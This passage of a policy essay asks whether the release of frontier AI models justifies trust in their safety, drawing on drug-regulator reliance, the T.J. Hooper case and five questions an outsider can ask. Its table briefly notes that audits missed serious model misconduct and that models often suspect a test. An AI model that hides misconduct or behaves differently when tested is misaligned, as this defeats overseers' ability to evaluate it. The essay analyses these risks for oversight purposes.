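*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so a possible flaw in the argument hardly changes them. The formula matters more when a developer reports a very low risk. Suppose a report implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the report is badly flawed and the risk is really 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, or 11 times the stated figure. A 5% chance of a serious flaw seems modest for AI risk reports, given that METR found one of Anthropic's published arguments insufficient to support its conclusion.

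### How drug regulators rely on one another

Institutions that must rely on others' decisions have written rules for doing it. Many countries lack the resources to examine every new medicine from scratch, so the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines in 2021 on how one drug regulator can rely on another's work. The regulator may give another authority's assessment significant weight, but it remains responsible for its own decision, which should discourage the diffusion of responsibility.

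The guidelines also tell the regulator to confirm that the product, including how it is manufactured, is essentially the same as the one the other authority assessed. The regulator should consider whether local conditions change the balance of benefit and risk, since a medicine that is stable in a cool country may spoil in a hot one. It should also rely only on an authority known to be competent. WHO evaluates regulators and publishes a list of those that meet its standards.

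The regulator also needs to see the other authority's reasons, ideally in full assessment reports. This is the biggest difference from the inference, which uses only the fact that somebody approved.

Few approvals of frontier AI would meet these conditions. The US government has withheld its framework for reviewing models, so another country can't tell what a US approval means. The product must also be the same as the one that was approved, which is easy to overlook when developers release new versions every few months.

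### Can a whole industry be careless?

In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owners could argue that most of their competitors didn't supply radios either.

A federal appeals court held the owners liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". A receiver cost little and could have saved the barges, and the court relied on that rather than on how many firms had adopted one.

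The facts were less clear-cut than the famous ruling suggests. The legal scholar Richard Epstein later pointed out that the trial judge had found that almost all such tugs carried radios, many of which belonged to the captains. Even so, US courts follow the ruling's principle, generally treating what an industry does as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it.

An onlooker can treat AI companies' conduct the same way. If none of them takes an easy and effective precaution, that doesn't make it unnecessary. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes moments, and would have been just as worthwhile in 2026 even if no AI company had ever done it.

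### Five questions an outsider can ask

An outsider can judge whether a safety check deserves trust without settling the science. Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, argues that judges can assess a disputed experiment by examining the people and institutions behind its safety case. They can ask whether the theory is well established, whether the work might contain errors, whether the assessors were too ready to believe the experiment was safe, whether they had conflicts of interest, and whether anyone lied.

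The five conditions lead to a similar set of questions, which a patient reader can often answer from system cards, risk reports, outside reviews and news reports.

- **Coverage:** Does a published document name this danger and describe a test for it on this version of the model?
- **Detection:** Has the test ever caught the danger, or a deliberately planted example of it? What result would have counted as bad?
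- **Stopping:** Has a bad result ever led to a costly delay or a cancelled release, and who has the power to order one?
- **Independence:** Did each organisation that approved the model collect its own evidence, or did it use the developer's?
- **Shared standard:** Has the developer said how much risk it accepts, and would the people exposed to the danger agree?

If an onlooker can't answer a question from the public record, the condition may still hold, but they have no reason to assume that it does. The table applies the questions to three dangers from frontier AI as of December 2026.

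| | Obvious chatbot fault, such as garbled dates | Misuse for biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control of an advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong. Huge numbers of people use the product daily | Good. Leading developers test for it | Partial. Alignment tests are the least developed |
| Detection | Strong. Users notice within days | Mixed. Some tests couldn't rule out the danger, and one developer's filters had an eleven-month gap | Weak. Audits missed serious misconduct, and models often suspect a test |
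| Stopping | Strong. Repairs are cheap and customers can leave | Partial. Developers usually add safeguards and release | Uncertain. Some delays, but policies allow for competition |
| Independence | Strong. Users judge from their own experience | Limited. Few outside testers, often with little time | Limited. Reviewers rely heavily on developers' information |
| Shared standard | Mostly. The users bear the cost | Doubtful. Victims would have no say | Doubtful. Victims would have no say |
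| Is it reasonable to rely on others going ahead? | Yes | Only a little, without published results for the model and its safeguards | Hardly at all |

Rough numbers show how different the three cases are. Suppose an observer again starts with a 20% probability that the risk is unacceptable, and that developers release 95% of the models whose risk is acceptable. For the chatbot fault, suppose there is a 99% chance that someone examines the problem, a 95% chance that they then find it, and a 95% chance that they then stop the release. Suppose the same three chances are 90%, 60% and 50% for weapons, and 70%, 30% and 30% for loss of control. Seeing the model released should then lower the observer's probability to about 3% for the chatbot fault and 16% for weapons, but it would stay at almost 20% for loss of control. These inputs are guesses, and other people could reasonably choose different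 ones. But for the loss of control figure to fall below 10%, the checks would have to stop more than half of the models that posed an unacceptable risk of it.

The first column covers only faults that users can see. Subtly bad medical advice from a chatbot would be hard to notice, so a chatbot that gives it may be more like the sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals bought.

The answer also depends on what the onlooker has to decide. A small business choosing a chatbot to draft its emails can reasonably copy larger firms, because it would soon notice a bad choice and could switch. A legislator deciding whether to require outside testing of frontier models has much less reason to be reassured by their release. Like the judges in the *T.J. Hooper* case, the legislator has to decide whether the industry's usual practice is good enough, and companies' use of it doesn't show that it is.
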